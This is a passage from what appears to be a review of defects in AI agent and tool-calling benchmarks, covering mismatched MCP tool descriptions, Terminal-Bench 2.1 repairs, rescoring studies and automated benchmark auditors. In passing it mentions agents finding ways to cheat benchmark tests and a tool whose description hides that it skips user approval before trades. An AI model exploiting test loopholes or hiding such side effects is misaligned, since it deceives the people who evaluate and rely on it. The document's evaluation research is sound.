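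A server's tools can change while it keeps running, and the registry does not show this. None of the 72,606 version records examined in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) contains tool definitions. A benchmark's maintainers therefore have to connect to each server and save its list of tools themselves.

They also cannot save much work by rechecking only the servers that have changed most. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry's server descriptions for 89 days. Rechecking the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next.

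### Descriptions that do not match the code

Some MCP tools have errors from the start. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. A language model compared the tools' descriptions with their code and found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.9 percent. Another 2,170 had no description. About 35 percent of the servers had at least one mismatched tool.

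The most common fault, in 35.4 percent of the mismatched tools, was a description that overstated what the code could do. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Another was supposed to ask the user for approval before placing a trade, but placed the trade immediately. About a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changing a file's permissions.

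People checked 200 tools the model had flagged and 200 it had not. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the unflagged ones had a mismatch. Because the model left most tools unflagged, a rate of five in 200 implies several hundred missed cases. If the rates hold for the whole collection, about 13 percent of the tools with descriptions have a mismatch, not the 11.2 percent the model flagged.

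A benchmark that uses a mismatched tool has the same fault, but nobody seems to have checked the servers in LiveMCPBench for mismatches. At the overall rate of 9.9 percent, about 52 of its 527 tools would have one. The true number could be much lower, because Mo and colleagues tested the tools. It also depends heavily on which servers they chose, since 8 percent of the servers in Shi and colleagues' collection had 60 percent of the mismatches.

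The effect of a mismatch on the verdict depends on whether the tool's output reveals it. A model that asks for the weather and gets exchange rates can see the problem and try another tool. If another suitable tool exists, the task is a fair test of a useful skill. Otherwise, the task may be impossible. The trading tool is worse, because its output need not reveal that it skipped the approval. LiveMCPBench's judge also reads the tool descriptions, so it could make the same mistake as the model and pass the run.

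### Repeatable scores or realistic ones

| Tools | Example | Are scores repeatable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live services | ToolBench, LiveMCPBench | Only while the services stay the same | Broken tools and changed data |
| Stored responses | StableToolBench's cache | Yes, for calls already stored | No response to a new call |
| Simulated responses | MirrorAPI | Mostly, if the simulator stays the same | Plausible but false results |
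| Local databases | Live API-Bench | Yes, apart from variation in the model | Fewer of the failures that real services have |

Frozen tools are better for ranking models because every model faces the same conditions, but live tools give a better idea of how a model would do in practice, where services fail and documentation is wrong. MirrorAPI's training data leaves out many of these difficulties because its developers removed responses that contradicted the documentation. Tools written for a benchmark can also be less varied than real ones. After removing exact duplicates, Afsar found that 16.7 percent of the tools in BFCL version 4's single-turn files closely resembled another tool, compared with 2.8 percent of real MCP tools. In UltraTool, another benchmark, the figure was only 0.3 percent.

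Researchers who rank models on live tools can reduce the effect of tool changes and failures on the ranking by running all the models in the same period, testing the tools beforehand and excluding any task with a broken tool from every model's score. When they add a new model months later, they need to rerun the old ones too. With simulated tools, they can make chosen calls fail, which Guo and colleagues suggest as an extension of MirrorAPI. This would test how models recover from errors while giving each model the same errors.

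## Terminal-Bench and other agent benchmarks: the same models before and after repair

Audits of tool-calling benchmarks seldom run the same models on both the original and the repaired tasks, and the BFCL re-evaluation changed its measure at the same time. Some audits of related benchmarks, which test agents on command-line work, data pipelines, database questions and written policies, give cleaner comparisons. Repairing nearly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench barely changed the ranking of 19 agents, but correcting about half of a sample of database questions produced a very different ranking.

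### What Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks at a command line, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each task has a written instruction, a software environment, a reference solution, tests that run when the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. An agent here is a model plus the program that gives it tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the benchmark's own Terminus-2.

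Before the release of version 2.0, people and language models reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat the tests. Within months, the public issue trackers still contained more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. On 6 May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, sort the faults into three kinds:

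- In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page.
- In eight tasks, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably.

Eight tasks had two kinds of fault. The release note had counted only nine tasks with changed dependencies.

The table shows the five repaired tasks with the largest gains and the one with the largest loss.

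| Task | Pass rate in 2.0 (%) | Pass rate in 2.1 (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0 | 80.0 | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0 | 69.2 | Instruction, environment, tests and limits |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0 | 66.7 | Tests |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0 | 53.3 | Instruction and tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0 | 66.7 | Instruction and memory limit |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3 | 36.7 | Reference solution |

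The repairs raised the average score on the whole benchmark by about 4.2 points, of which 3.4 came from the five tasks with the largest gains. Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. In overfull-hbox, a broken build had left nothing to compare an agent's output against, so the tests passed work that the repaired tests reject.

Only the tests changed in the two polyglot tasks, so agents had probably been solving them before the repair. In the other three tasks with large gains, the instruction changed too, so some of the gain may come from a clearer or easier task, as with Amazon's repair of τ-bench. Buchanan and colleagues tried to limit this effect by relaxing the test, where possible, instead of rewriting the instruction. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had earlier repaired 11 of the same tasks by writing the test's requirements into the instruction, which gives the agent part of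 the solution. Version 2.1 still has new instructions for 11 of its 28 repaired tasks.

### How the audit worked

Buchanan and colleagues divided the audit among three AI agents. The first collected the task's files, records of earlier runs and reports from users. The second classified the fault and drafted a repair. The third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The agents could only propose changes, and the maintainers decided which to accept.

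Two strong auditors, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, usually identified the same kind of fault, with an agreement score of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement among cheaper models about which tasks had outside changes was poor (0.21 to 0.41). The team therefore relies on rerunning the reference solution, which fails if an outside change has broken it.

Measured against the final list of repairs, the workflow had a precision of 57.1 percent and a recall of 71.4 percent. It flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20, and missed eight other tasks that they repaired. Its true accuracy may be lower, because it helped decide which tasks went on the list.

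The workflow flagged 14 of 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, and reviewers confirmed 12. The workflow missed a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. These faults most closely resemble the wrong reference actions in τ-bench, and rerunning a reference solution does not reveal them.

### Whether the agents changed order

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points (about 11 tasks), and rose three places. Codex with GPT-5.4 gained less than expected from its original score. The two weakest agents, both below 40 percent on the original version, lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks are hard, so agents that seldom solve hard tasks had little to gain.

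The paper plots the agents' scores without listing them, but its rank statistics are enough to show that some agents changed order. With 19 agents and no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (19 × 360),

where d is the number of places an agent moved. The reported value of 0.958 gives Σd² = 48. No agent moved more than three places, so the moves add up to at least 48/3 = 16 places. A swap between neighbours moves two agents by one place each, so at least eight of the 171 pairs changed order. Kendall's correlation can therefore be no higher than about 0.91.

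Some of these swaps are probably due to chance, since the agents ran again on the repaired version and many have similar scores. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for version 2.1, Codex with GPT-5.5 has 83.4 percent and Claude Code with Claude 5 Fable has 83.1, each plus or minus about 2 points. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first in October with 87.64 percent and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27. One task is worth 1.1 points, so a single remaining fault that affected only one of the two models could decide which came first. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with a newer version.

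### Time limits

More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. The share was 18 percent with Google's Gemini CLI and 68 percent with Claude Code.

The time limit strongly affects comparisons between agent programs. With GPT-5.4 as the model, Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 under the standard limits. When both had up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The standard score therefore ranks agents partly by speed. That is reasonable if the benchmark should measure speed, but the score alone does not show whether an agent was too slow or unable to do the task.

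Extra time can also change the effect of a repair. With larger time budgets, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0, counting a task as solved if it succeeded at least once. It overtook GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed.

Where a limit had caused failures, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. They did not try to find the best limit for each task.

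### ELT-Bench-Verified

In ELT-Bench, an agent must extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into new tables. The benchmark has 100 tasks with 203 target tables, and a table passes only if all its columns match the reference.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini et al., 2026) examined the failures of one agent, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model diagnosed each of the 660 columns that the evaluator had rejected, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis.

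| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the agent | 442 | None |
| Evaluator rejected an equivalent value | 156 | Looser comparison |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | None |
| Reference value with no reasonable derivation | 30 | Column removed |

One description asks for a country's "GNP growth rate". For Aruba, the agent gave 0.0441 and the reference has 4.41, which is the same rate expressed as a percentage, so the evaluator rejected the whole column. Zanoli and colleagues did not change the ambiguous descriptions because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requests.

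To decide what to do about the 30 wrong references, the researchers asked three engineers to write their own queries from the task description and source data. On average, a pair of engineers got the same result for only 57.8 percent of the columns, and for six columns all three got different results. The engineers' results matched the auditing model's proposed corrections only 36.7 percent of the time. Any replacement would have been arbitrary, so they removed the columns.

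SWE-Agent's score rose from 46 tables to 66 (22.7 to 32.5 percent). The looser comparison alone added 15 tables, the removals alone added four, and one table needed both. A simpler agent using the same model rose from 41 tables to 66, so SWE-Agent's small lead became a tie. The audit had examined only SWE-Agent's failures, which if anything should have favoured SWE-Agent. The reported costs cover one run of each agent, so the corrected scores seem to come from rescoring stored results. If so, variation between runs does not explain the gains.

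The share of defective tasks was again much larger than the change in score. Of the 81 tasks in the audit, 67 (83 percent) had at least one benchmark fault. Correcting the faults let only 20 more of the 203 tables pass, because most tables also contained real mistakes.

The corrected score may still be too low. Engineers checked 15 of the 474 columns that both the old and new evaluators rejected, and judged seven equivalent to the reference. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the result conflicts with the review that blamed the agent for most of those mismatches.

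### The reordering of text-to-SQL agents

The largest change in ranking was in Jin and Zhu's audit of database-query agents, where the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32. With 16 agents, the 95 percent interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.7.

The two leaders, Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, fell to seventh and 11th place. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score rose slightly, because most of the others gained far more.

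Before the corrections, CHESS ranked seventh with 62 of the 100 questions answered correctly, and MAC-SQL's reported gain implies that it ranked 14th with 58, so eight agents were within four questions of one another. The corrections changed an average of 24 verdicts per agent, about 16 from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail.

Wrong reference queries don't explain all of this reordering. Jin and Zhu corrected 41 queries and also rewrote 19 questions and 17 of the background notes that agents receive. They compared partly corrected versions with the fully corrected one to test how much each kind of correction mattered.

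| Version compared with the fully corrected one | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Everything corrected except the database contents | 0.95 |
| Only the queries corrected, by the auditing model | 0.73 |
| Only the queries corrected, by people | 0.59 |

The new questions and notes seem to have affected the ranking too, since the ranking after correcting only the queries had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after the full correction. For example, SFT CodeS-15B newly failed 13 questions, and the question or its notes had changed in ten of them. By contrast, only the query had been corrected in 12 of the 26 questions that CHESS newly passed, so its rise is good evidence that the old references had penalised correct work.

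These errors are also hard to remove. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from the same benchmark and found 68 wrong annotations. The benchmark's maintainers had organised an expert review in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors were still in the updated release. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37 percent of the development set is wrong, and that a gap of less than about 5 points between two systems does not reliably show which is better. By that standard, the leading system cannot be reliably ranked above the next 20.

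### Policy benchmarks: rescoring the same answers

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, such as tax returns. They separated two effects of benchmark errors that most audits combine. They measured the effect on scoring by keeping each model's answers and correcting only the reference or the evaluator. They measured the effect on models' later decisions by changing the intermediate results that a benchmark gives to the model and collecting new answers.

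| Benchmark | What changed | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, correct of 300 | References | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench SARA, correct of 96 | Reading of numbers | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA, score in percent | Missing answers | 58.6 → 58.6 | 52.3 → 47.9 | 58.0 → 47.2 |

In RuleArena Tax, taxpayers must enter zero on the form when one subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the reference answers kept the negative number. In one case, the reference answer was a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting the error changed 27 reference answers and cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to four, but the order of the three models stayed the same.

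The SARA evaluator deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. The original scores mostly reflected whether a model had written cents. Luna went from first to last after the correction, but it had led by only one case before and trailed Haiku by only four afterward, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the models.

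The ConditionalQA evaluator skipped any question with a missing answer. Luna had 24 missing answers and Gemma had 53, because their output did not fit the requested format. Counting these as failures put Luna 0.7 points ahead of Gemma, which had led by 5.7. Both ways of scoring used the same reference answers.

### Wrong intermediate steps

In OpenExempt, models work out how much of a debtor's property the law protects from creditors. Some tasks give the model intermediate amounts as solved steps, and some of those amounts are wrong. Xiao and Cai wrote a simplified question for 69 of these cases and asked it with the original amounts, with corrected amounts and with no amounts.

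| Amounts supplied | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| Corrected | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| None | 69 | 69 | 69 |

All three models solved every case on their own, but with the original amounts Haiku failed 19 cases and ranked last. Treating a supplied amount as an upper limit changes the final answer in a group of 19 cases, and Haiku failed 16 of these. Each model answered only once per version, so the differences of one to three cases mean little. Haiku's drop is much larger, and rescoring could not correct it because the wrong amounts had affected its answers.

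Rerunning the reference code did not expose these errors because the same code had produced the amounts and reproduced them exactly. Xiao and Cai found the fault by comparing the benchmark's intermediate steps with its final references, which conflicted in 33 of 100 cases. For one car worth $8,200, the intermediate step listed $4,450 as the most a provision could protect, but the final reference used the same provision to protect the full $8,200.

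A reference program can produce the correct answer even when its code is wrong. One program in another benchmark, DeonticBench, counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer's own allowance. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the total of 4,000 dollars was correct.

### Which results carry over to tool calling

Evaluators that reject equivalent work are the most direct parallel. BFCL's tyre-pressure task fails a model for writing 32.0 instead of 32, much as SARA failed models for writing cents. Xiao and Cai also describe a fault in the banking tasks of τ³-bench, which version 1.0.1 fixed. State comparison is supposed to ignore extra lookups, but the compared data included a log of tool calls, so an agent could fail for making one more valid lookup than the reference. Because the fault penalised agents that double-check, it could have affected some models more than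 others, but Xiao and Cai did not measure its effect on scores.

Graders can also accept wrong answers. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, requires an agent to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budget covers it. Xiao and Cai found that replies with the right totals but the wrong budget decisions received full credit. τ-bench has the same weakness where it checks replies by searching for required text.

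The OpenExempt experiment suggests a risk for benchmarks that put reference calls into a model's history, as *Switchcraft* does when it splits BFCL's conversations into single turns. A wrong early call could mislead a model that relies on the history but have little effect on one that checks it. The effect may differ in size because a model with tools can look up the true state, while the models in Xiao and Cai's experiment had no tools.

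Time limits and outside changes matter less for BFCL's multi-turn tasks and τ-bench than for ToolBench and LiveMCPBench, because the first two use simulated services that respond quickly and do not depend on the internet.

The size of the change in ranking is the result least likely to hold for other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's 19 agents scored from below 40 percent to around 80 percent, so repairs worth a few points could reorder only agents with similar scores. The text-to-SQL agents' scores were much closer together, and the corrections affected a larger share of the questions. Many of those agents were also built specifically for database questions, which makes it more likely that some had learned the annotators' habits. General-purpose models are less likely to have learned such habits from a tool-calling benchmark, unless their developers trained them on its reference trajectories.

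## How defects are classified, and programs that search for them

Auditors classify benchmark defects differently and count them in different units, so their error rates cannot be compared directly. Two systems from 2026 use language models to search for defects. With a strong model, they find 54 to 67 percent of the defects that experts or maintainers had found independently, for roughly 12 to 60 cents a task. People still have to check the results, because many of the findings are not real defects.

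### The same defect in six classifications

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, an auditing program released in April 2026. Its classification is the most detailed, with four categories and 14 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format |
| Evaluation | Bias against equivalent solutions, mismatch with the instruction, valid outputs not covered, wrong tolerance, randomness ignored |
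| Instruction | Missing requirements, contradictions, impossible task |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting software, wrong file paths, too few resources |

Tu and colleagues developed these categories on scientific computing tasks, and they fit tool-use benchmarks imperfectly. A schema with the wrong parameter type could count as a contradictory instruction, but no subcategory clearly covers a tool with faulty code, such as BFCL's headlight function. Such faults were the most common kind in the BFCL audit.

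*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects into only three categories: instruction, environment and evaluation. The paper's system, Auto Benchmark Audit (May 2026), treats a wrong reference answer as an evaluation fault.

The classifications differ on defects such as the one in BFCL's task 10, which needs one call to move a file and another to rename it. Either order gives the user the same result, but a model that renames the file first fails because only the reference's order passes.

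| Classification | Main categories | What it counts | Where a rigid call order belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of BFCL | Schema, implementation, trajectory or evaluation | Tasks | Trajectory or evaluation |
| Review of 496 runs | Evaluator failures, such as scoring only the final answer | Runs | A wrong verdict in each run that used the other order |
| Loophole audit of τ²-bench | Five kinds of loophole, and annotation conflicts | Policy clauses and the tasks they affect | Loophole, if the policy does not require that order |
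| τ³-bench's labels for its fixes | Include loophole prevention, incorrect actions and ambiguous instructions | Repaired tasks | Loophole prevention |
| BenchGuard | Reference, evaluation, instruction, environment | Findings | Evaluation or instruction |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Instruction, environment, evaluation | Tasks, by their most serious defect | Evaluation or instruction |

Cao has a specific rule about call order for cases like airline task 32, where an upgrade is followed by a flight change. The maintainers of τ³-bench also treat that task as a loophole, but they agree with Cao on only four of the seven affected tasks. They label the other three as incorrect actions or ambiguous instructions.

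The label can influence the repair. If an auditor blames the evaluator, the obvious repair is to make it accept both orders, but if the auditor blames the instruction, maintainers may instead specify the order in the request. BenchGuard prompts its auditing model to blame the instruction whenever a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, which probably helps explain why missing requirements are BenchGuard's most common finding.

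### Why the error rates are not comparable

Suppose the rigid order affects 20 tasks in a benchmark of 100, and a model uses the other order in five of them. An audit of the tasks would correctly report that 20 percent are defective, a review of the model's runs that 5 percent of the verdicts are wrong, and an audit of the policy that it has one loophole.

The reported defect rate depends as much on the threshold for a defect as on the unit counted. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, Auto Benchmark Audit found major defects in 44 of 108 tasks (41 percent). Including tasks with only minor defects raises the figure to about 84 percent.

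Auditors can disagree even when they apply the same classification to the same tasks. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five models on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 43 findings and Gemini 3.0 Flash reported 114. GPT-5.4 reported 23 cases in which the evaluator did not cover all valid outputs, while Gemini 3.0 Flash reported none.

### How BenchGuard audits a task

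BenchGuard puts a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment description into a single prompt. A language model identifies the task's requirements, traces the reference solution line by line, and checks whether the evaluation script tests what the instruction requires. The model then looks for missing requirements and software problems. Ordinary code runs additional fixed checks.

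The prompt has rules to keep the list of findings manageable. If one fix would resolve two findings, the model reports them as one. The model leaves out details that an agent could discover for itself, such as column names in a data file, but reports hidden choices of method.

Each finding has a severity. A critical defect makes the task impossible, a high one changes the verdict on valid solutions, a medium one affects some valid approaches, and a low one matters only in unusual cases. The auditing model also gives its confidence that the defect is real:

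- "confirmed" for 0.8 or higher
- "likely" for 0.55 to 0.79
- "possible" for 0.3 to 0.54

BenchGuard discards any finding with a lower confidence score. The word "confirmed" is misleading because it reflects only the score the model assigns, and Tu and colleagues warn that these scores are not calibrated probabilities.

A *definition-level* audit uses only the benchmark's own files. An *execution-level* audit also uses a program written by an agent, the program's result and the evaluator's log. This extra evidence can reveal, for example, a tolerance so strict that a correct program fails.

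The extra evidence helped on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, where GPT-5.4 found 10 of 12 known defects, up from 7. On BIXBench, where the auditors received only summaries of the agents' work, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 of 24 known defects to 16, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8.

### What BenchGuard found

ScienceAgentBench confirmed all 12 defects on that list. In one task, the instruction names one data file, but the reference solution reads another. In another task, the instruction asks for molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the evaluator searches for drug names.

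Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects from the definitions alone, and the other four models found seven each. These figures overstate the share of defects BenchGuard finds, because the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audits and so leaves out any defect that every auditor missed.

BIXBench is a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues broke these revisions down into 24 defects. Each of the five models exactly identified between eight and 13 of the defects, and together they identified 20. Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

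Claude Opus 4.6 made 66 findings across all 50 tasks, and 21 of them (32 percent) at least partly matched an expert's revision. The paper reports a higher precision, 67.7 percent, because it counts only the 31 findings on the 17 revised tasks. A maintainer would not know in advance which tasks those were.

Some of the unmatched findings may be defects that the experts missed. The researchers read all 272 unmatched findings from the five models in under an hour and judged 24 of them, from five tasks, to be strong candidates. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples although the instruction doesn't mention it, and all five models flagged this. Counting Claude's five strong candidates raises its share of useful findings to 39 percent.

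The ScienceAgentBench team later released a corrected version, based partly on BenchGuard's findings. Three Qwen3 models without further training scored 0.3 to 1.7 points higher on it and ranked in the same order as before.

BenchGuard is not designed for conversations or for interactive tasks without fixed checks, and Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool use to future work. They tried it on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs from scratch. It reported 114 likely defects across 45 of the 200 tasks, and the maintainers have confirmed some of them.

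### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues let the auditing model explore a benchmark's files instead of giving it everything in one prompt. One agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's parts are. Another, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, searches the files for defects. In *static mode* it reads only the task, while in *trajectory mode* it also reads test results and records of agents' runs.

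To apply the rubric, the auditor imagines giving only the instruction to five competent developers and considers whether most would produce a solution that passes. A clear instruction has a severity of 0, however hard the work is. A gap in the instruction scores 1 if an expert could fill it with some effort, and 2, which counts as a major defect, if no amount of expertise could fill it.

The static audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major defects in 25.7 percent of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent. The share with major defects ranged from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety benchmarks. For agent and tool-use benchmarks it was 20.6 percent.

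| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major defects | Minor defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 0 | 5 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 44 | 47 |
| TheAgentCompany | 100 | 34 | 27 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 60 | 75 |

One Toolathlon task asks for the names of three researchers, but the evaluator checks for only two. It also accepts anyone with a matching name, so a different person named Lei Zhang would pass.

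The 168 benchmarks do not include BFCL or the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The low count for τ²-bench's telecom tasks therefore does not show whether the system would have found the wrong references and loopholes in the airline tasks.

### How accurate the two systems are

Wang and colleagues compared their system with BenchGuard on the same tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both. They also compared their system's findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had proposed independently. In this table, recall is the share of known defects that the system found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a known defect. The first figure in each pair counts only exact matches, and the second also counts partial matches.

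| Benchmark | System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIXBench | BenchGuard | 54.2 / 79.2 | 38.7 / 67.7 |
| BIXBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5 / 79.2 | 50.0 / 71.4 |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 83.3 / 91.7 | not given / 58.1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3 / 91.7 | 40.7 / 51.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7 / 81.0 | 58.3 / 70.8 |

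Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard differ in exact recall on BIXBench by two defects, too few to show which system is better. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about 60 cents a task with Opus 4.7, compared with 12 cents for BenchGuard with Opus 4.6.

The Terminal-Bench result depends on what counts as a defect. The maintainers' proposal covered 22 tasks, but Wang and colleagues excluded four because they considered the repairs routine maintenance, such as raising a memory limit. If those four count as missed defects, exact recall falls from 14 of 21 to 14 of 25, or 56 percent. The system also reported 11 findings on seven tasks with major defects that the proposal did not cover, and reviewers fully agreed with eight of them.

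Reviewers also checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73 percent and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. For a sample of 30 minor findings, the figures were 63 and 83 percent. They did not check a sample of tasks that the system had rated clean, so the true share of defective tasks could be higher or lower than the 25.7 percent reported.

### Finding suspect tasks from patterns of results

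Statistical methods can flag suspect tasks without anyone reading them. A model that does well on the rest of a benchmark should be more likely to pass any given task. If weak models tend to pass a task that strong ones tend to fail, the reference or the evaluator may be wrong.

In this invented example, five models attempt three tasks:

| Model | Passes on 20 other tasks | Ordinary task | Hard task | Suspect task |
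|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | 15 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 12 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| D | 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E | 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Correlation with other passes | | 0.89 | 0.68 | −0.54 |

Only the suspect task has a negative correlation. The hard task's correlation is positive because only the strongest model passed it.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give a mathematical basis for this method. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark measures about its ability. The probability that a model with ability θ passes a task of difficulty z is then

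P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

The probability that a model passes a task rises with the model's ability on every task, so each task's results should correlate positively with the total score and with every other task's results. The researchers rank tasks by how far they depart from this pattern, and experts examine the ones that depart most.

The method was applied to nine question-answering and safety benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. The share of these that were faulty was as high as 84 percent. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", a fault similar to the one in BFCL's tyre-pressure task.

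Truong and colleagues also cite an earlier revision of GSM8K as evidence that a few faults can matter a great deal. About 5 percent of the questions were invalid, and correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Leading models score close to 100 percent on GSM8K, so a few questions can determine their order.

The method cannot detect an impossible task that every model fails, because the task's results do not vary and there is no correlation to calculate. It would therefore miss some of the worst defects in τ-bench's airline set.

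A check based on correlations between tasks can also flag sound tasks when a benchmark measures several skills. For example, some airline tasks require an agent to refuse a request, while others require it to complete a complicated booking. If cautious agents do better on the refusals and worse on the bookings, scores on the two kinds of task can correlate negatively even though both are sound.

Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. BFCL's official repository has results for 109 models, which should be enough if they come from a wide range of developers. Princeton's 13 airline agents are too few.

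### Whether auditors mistake difficulty for error

An auditing model that cannot solve a task might wrongly report it as defective. To prevent this, Auto Benchmark Audit's rubric gives hard but clear tasks a severity of 0, and reviewers rejected outright only about five of the audit's 56 major findings. The statistical method also distinguishes hard tasks from defective ones, as the hard task in the example shows.

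But judgments about what a competent person could infer remain subjective. One Toolathlon task asks agents to find sources for information about AI models, with priority given to official websites. The auditor reported a major defect because, for one model, the evaluator accepted only a personal copy of a code repository, but the human reviewer disagreed.

Models also differ in what they identify as the cause of a failure. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), four models reviewed the same 20 failed runs of a financial research agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed three of the failures to the benchmark, and the other three models attributed none to it. The researchers also made 12 calls to two Claude models about another set of runs. The recommendations for the same failure varied between changing the prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's architecture.

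### Shared blind spots

An auditing model that makes the same unstated assumption as the person who wrote a task will not flag the instruction as incomplete. A tested model that makes the same assumption will pass, so the scores will not reveal the omission either.

Using models from several developers helps find more defects. On BIXBench, five models from three developers together identified 20 of the 24 defects, seven more than the best single model, but all five missed one ambiguous definition. On ScienceAgentBench, only Claude Opus 4.6 detected that test data had leaked into a task's reference solution, even when all five models had access to an agent's program.

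Some defects are hard for any model to find by reading. Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode flagged 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected previously accepted repairs on 251 tasks. An auditor reading a weak test may not see what the test misses until someone submits a plausible but incorrect repair.

An audit's own code can also be wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an audit that reformatted questions to test whether scores would change. The scorer built its prompts with different code, so on two benchmarks none of the formatting changes reached it. The unchanged scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the benchmarks were robust to formatting.

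### Repairs that favour the models under test

Suppose models A and B would each pass 80 of 100 tasks on a sound benchmark. Ten defective tasks wrongly fail A and ten others wrongly fail B, so both score 70. An auditor who reads only A's failures will find and repair the ten tasks that wrongly failed A. A then scores 80 while B still scores 70, a 10-point gap between equally good models.

A definition-level audit reduces this risk because it does not use any model's results. Auditors who use runs can reduce it by reading both passes and failures from several developers' models. Examining only one agent's failures does not always favor that agent. ELT-Bench-Verified did this, but a second agent gained more from the repairs.

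Wang and colleagues tested whether trajectory mode just flags the tasks that agents fail. On most of the benchmarks they compared, it also reported major findings in many tasks that agents had passed, sometimes in more of them than static mode did. This result is reassuring, but it does not show whether the findings favour particular models.

Deleting flagged tasks can also change a ranking. When the researchers removed every task that trajectory mode had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, one agent rose from 15th place to seventh, although it had originally trailed the seventh-placed agent by only 2 points. Average scores rose by 9.9 percent. Removing sound but difficult tasks would also have raised the scores, so the increase does not show that the flagged tasks were defective.

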